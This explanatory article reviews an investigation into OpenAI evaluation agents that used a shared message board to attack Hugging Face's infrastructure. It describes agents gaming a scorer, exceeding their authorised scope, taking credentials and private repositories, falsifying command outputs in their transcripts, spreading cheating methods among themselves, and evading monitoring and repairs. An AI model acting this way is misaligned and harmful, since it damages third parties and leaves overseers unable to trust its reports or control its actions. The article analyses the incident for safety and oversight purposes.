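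Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose private data. A second agent reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in.

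More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack, and about 700 joined in all. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Shortly after 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that investigators had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think some outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

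Early reports, including Fortune (2026) in July, described the agents as looking for solutions in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report still takes this view. Wijk and colleagues instead conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. They had a language model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions for about 30 percent.

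The investigators didn't have time to check those labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. Their conclusion is still more convincing, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal. With either motive, the attack began as an ordinary attempt to get a passing score.

The incident is stronger evidence for the worry about scale than any count of edited tests. OpenAI gave no agent a reason to attack another company, and the agents usually recognised that this was outside their task. One noted that the attack was out of scope, added "task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. If seeing others cheat makes an agent more willing to cheat, communication between agents makes cheating more likely as well as spreading the method.

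Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group, which would be unexpected if each agent were simply chasing its own score. In rare cases, agents also steered each other toward restraint. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. If each agent had independently had a 1 percent chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so would have been about one in 500,000. It would be a mistake to count on one of 700 near-copies to leak a secret, even though someone in a group of 700 people probably would have. The agents also had no obvious way to report anything, and giving them one might help.

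OpenAI calls the incident an outlier because it combined impossible tasks, a very persistent model and messages from other agents. In a test OpenAI created afterwards, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it had the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This is a good reason not to expect the same conduct from an ordinary coding assistant. However, OpenAI chose and ran the test itself, and even with a hundredfold reduction, a company that runs a hundred times as many agents could see as many incidents as before.

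### What the monitoring covered

OpenAI had a security tool that monitored its internal network for suspicious activity, but its monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on employees' coding agents and didn't cover these tests. The company had also switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking, because they would have interfered with the measurement.

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What happened next |
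|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using such boards in June |
| 27 June | The security tool detected scanning inside the network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents with a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After heavy agent traffic had brought down the package service, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed security tests on 7 July |
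| 13 July | Hugging Face was responding to an intrusion | It cut off the attackers, and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs within six hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them |

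OpenAI learned of its agents' part in the attack nine days after they got in, and four days after the victim had announced it. Even the alert of 19 July was about a separate incident, in which agents running on a different internal model had found material the earlier agents left behind and were using it to take control of OpenAI's own systems. The first group's discoveries were still spreading more than a week after most of that group had stopped.

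The missing coverage was a serious gap, but it can't be the whole explanation, because people had seen the message boards in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says that in early July its incident response leaders didn't know about the message board or why it mattered. Staff had not told the right people about the board in almost six weeks, although the agents had spread the idea of one among themselves within hours.

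The account of who noticed what comes from OpenAI, and the outside investigators can't confirm it. OpenAI chose the dates their work covered, and the two sides agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

In OpenAI's replay, the newer monitors raised an early alert. They might well have done the same at the time, since the agents discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning. But people also received an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI's newer 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity may therefore matter as much as the better monitors.

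### What one shared trace exposed

The investigation itself offers some of the best evidence that familiar cheating will stay manageable. OpenAI first gave the outside team about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for various signs of the intrusion. This set contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. OpenAI then searched for one short piece of text that appeared whenever an agent used the main board, and found 1,196 transcripts.

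Wijk and colleagues checked how complete the final set was by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each one to its author. They identified the likely author of 99. Because the agents had all used the same board, anyone who knew about it could find nearly all of them at once, which would have been much harder if each agent had cheated in a different way.

Random checks would probably have worked too, though perhaps not soon enough. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, 4 percent of them had used the board by the end of the incident, so 75 transcripts picked at random would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one of theirs. Three hours after the first message, when only 53 agents had posted, the same chance would have required reading about 1,700. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so only automated readers could have kept up.

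The search was much better at finding the agents than at establishing everything they had done. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained a falsified command or output. In one test, a command that should have produced one word was recorded as producing another. All the falsification the investigators found was small and easy to spot, and preparing it left visible traces. However, their first search for deception missed it altogether, and a later one overlooked several cases.

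OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs, but the disagreement matters because most of the monitors described so far rely on the record being true. Agents can also share ways of falsifying the record. At least three agents seem to have falsified it early on without their methods spreading. Then another agent posted a working method on the board with instructions, others improved on it, and nearly a hundred agents tried the results.

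The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies from it, but aren't confident they would have caught one.

### Why one repair was not enough

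A shared trick can be blocked for every agent at once, but agents may then find another. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the weakness that had given agents administrator control, withdrew the credentials they had shared, and replaced the package service with a fresh copy, which erased all the messages. Within a day or so of the restart, agents had found a different way onto the internet and set up a new board.

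One reason is that the repair changed the service but not the model. According to OpenAI, the research model was being trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet existed. It had probably learned that the package service was a good place to look for help, and erasing the messages couldn't undo that. A company that finds a shared trick may need to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version, as well as fix whatever the trick exploited.

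The repair also left the agents with the same reason to cheat, because the tasks were still impossible and the agents still had enough computing budget to keep trying for days. Removing the 198 unsolved tasks might have prevented much of the trouble, since nearly all the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. But removing them would also make the test less informative, because some may only be very hard, and the test should show when a new model can suddenly solve one.

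### Whether this was still familiar cheating

There is a good case that the agents' cheating was familiar. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, a problem it has studied for a decade. The agents looked for answers, exchanged notes during a test and faked evidence of their own work, all of which students did long before computers. Using a password that somebody has left in public is also an old trick. A monitor could have noticed agents writing that they were cheating without understanding the technical details of the attack.

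The case against is that a familiar kind of dishonesty can involve a new method. The agents used several software flaws that nobody had reported, so no list of forbidden actions could have included them. OpenAI also calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Anyone who had prepared for familiar cheating by protecting test files and looking for hard-coded answers wouldn't have been checking for these attacks.

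Cheating counts as familiar here if the trick is familiar, whatever the motive. By that definition, calculating the flag was familiar cheating, but most of the attack on Hugging Face was not. The agents' motive stayed familiar throughout, but they moved on to stranger methods when they expected the simple one to fail. This explanation fits OpenAI's finding that agents were more likely to use the board when they had more room to reason.

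The incident also suggests that a sensible defence may push agents towards more harmful cheating. Many people would recommend the check that these agents worked so hard to defeat, but merely believing it existed seems to have pushed them from faking a score towards attacking another company. One incident can't show how often this happens, and leaving out the check would have meant accepting the false scores. But a company that blocks the easy cheats should probably watch its agents more closely afterwards, particularly on tasks they have no honest way to finish.
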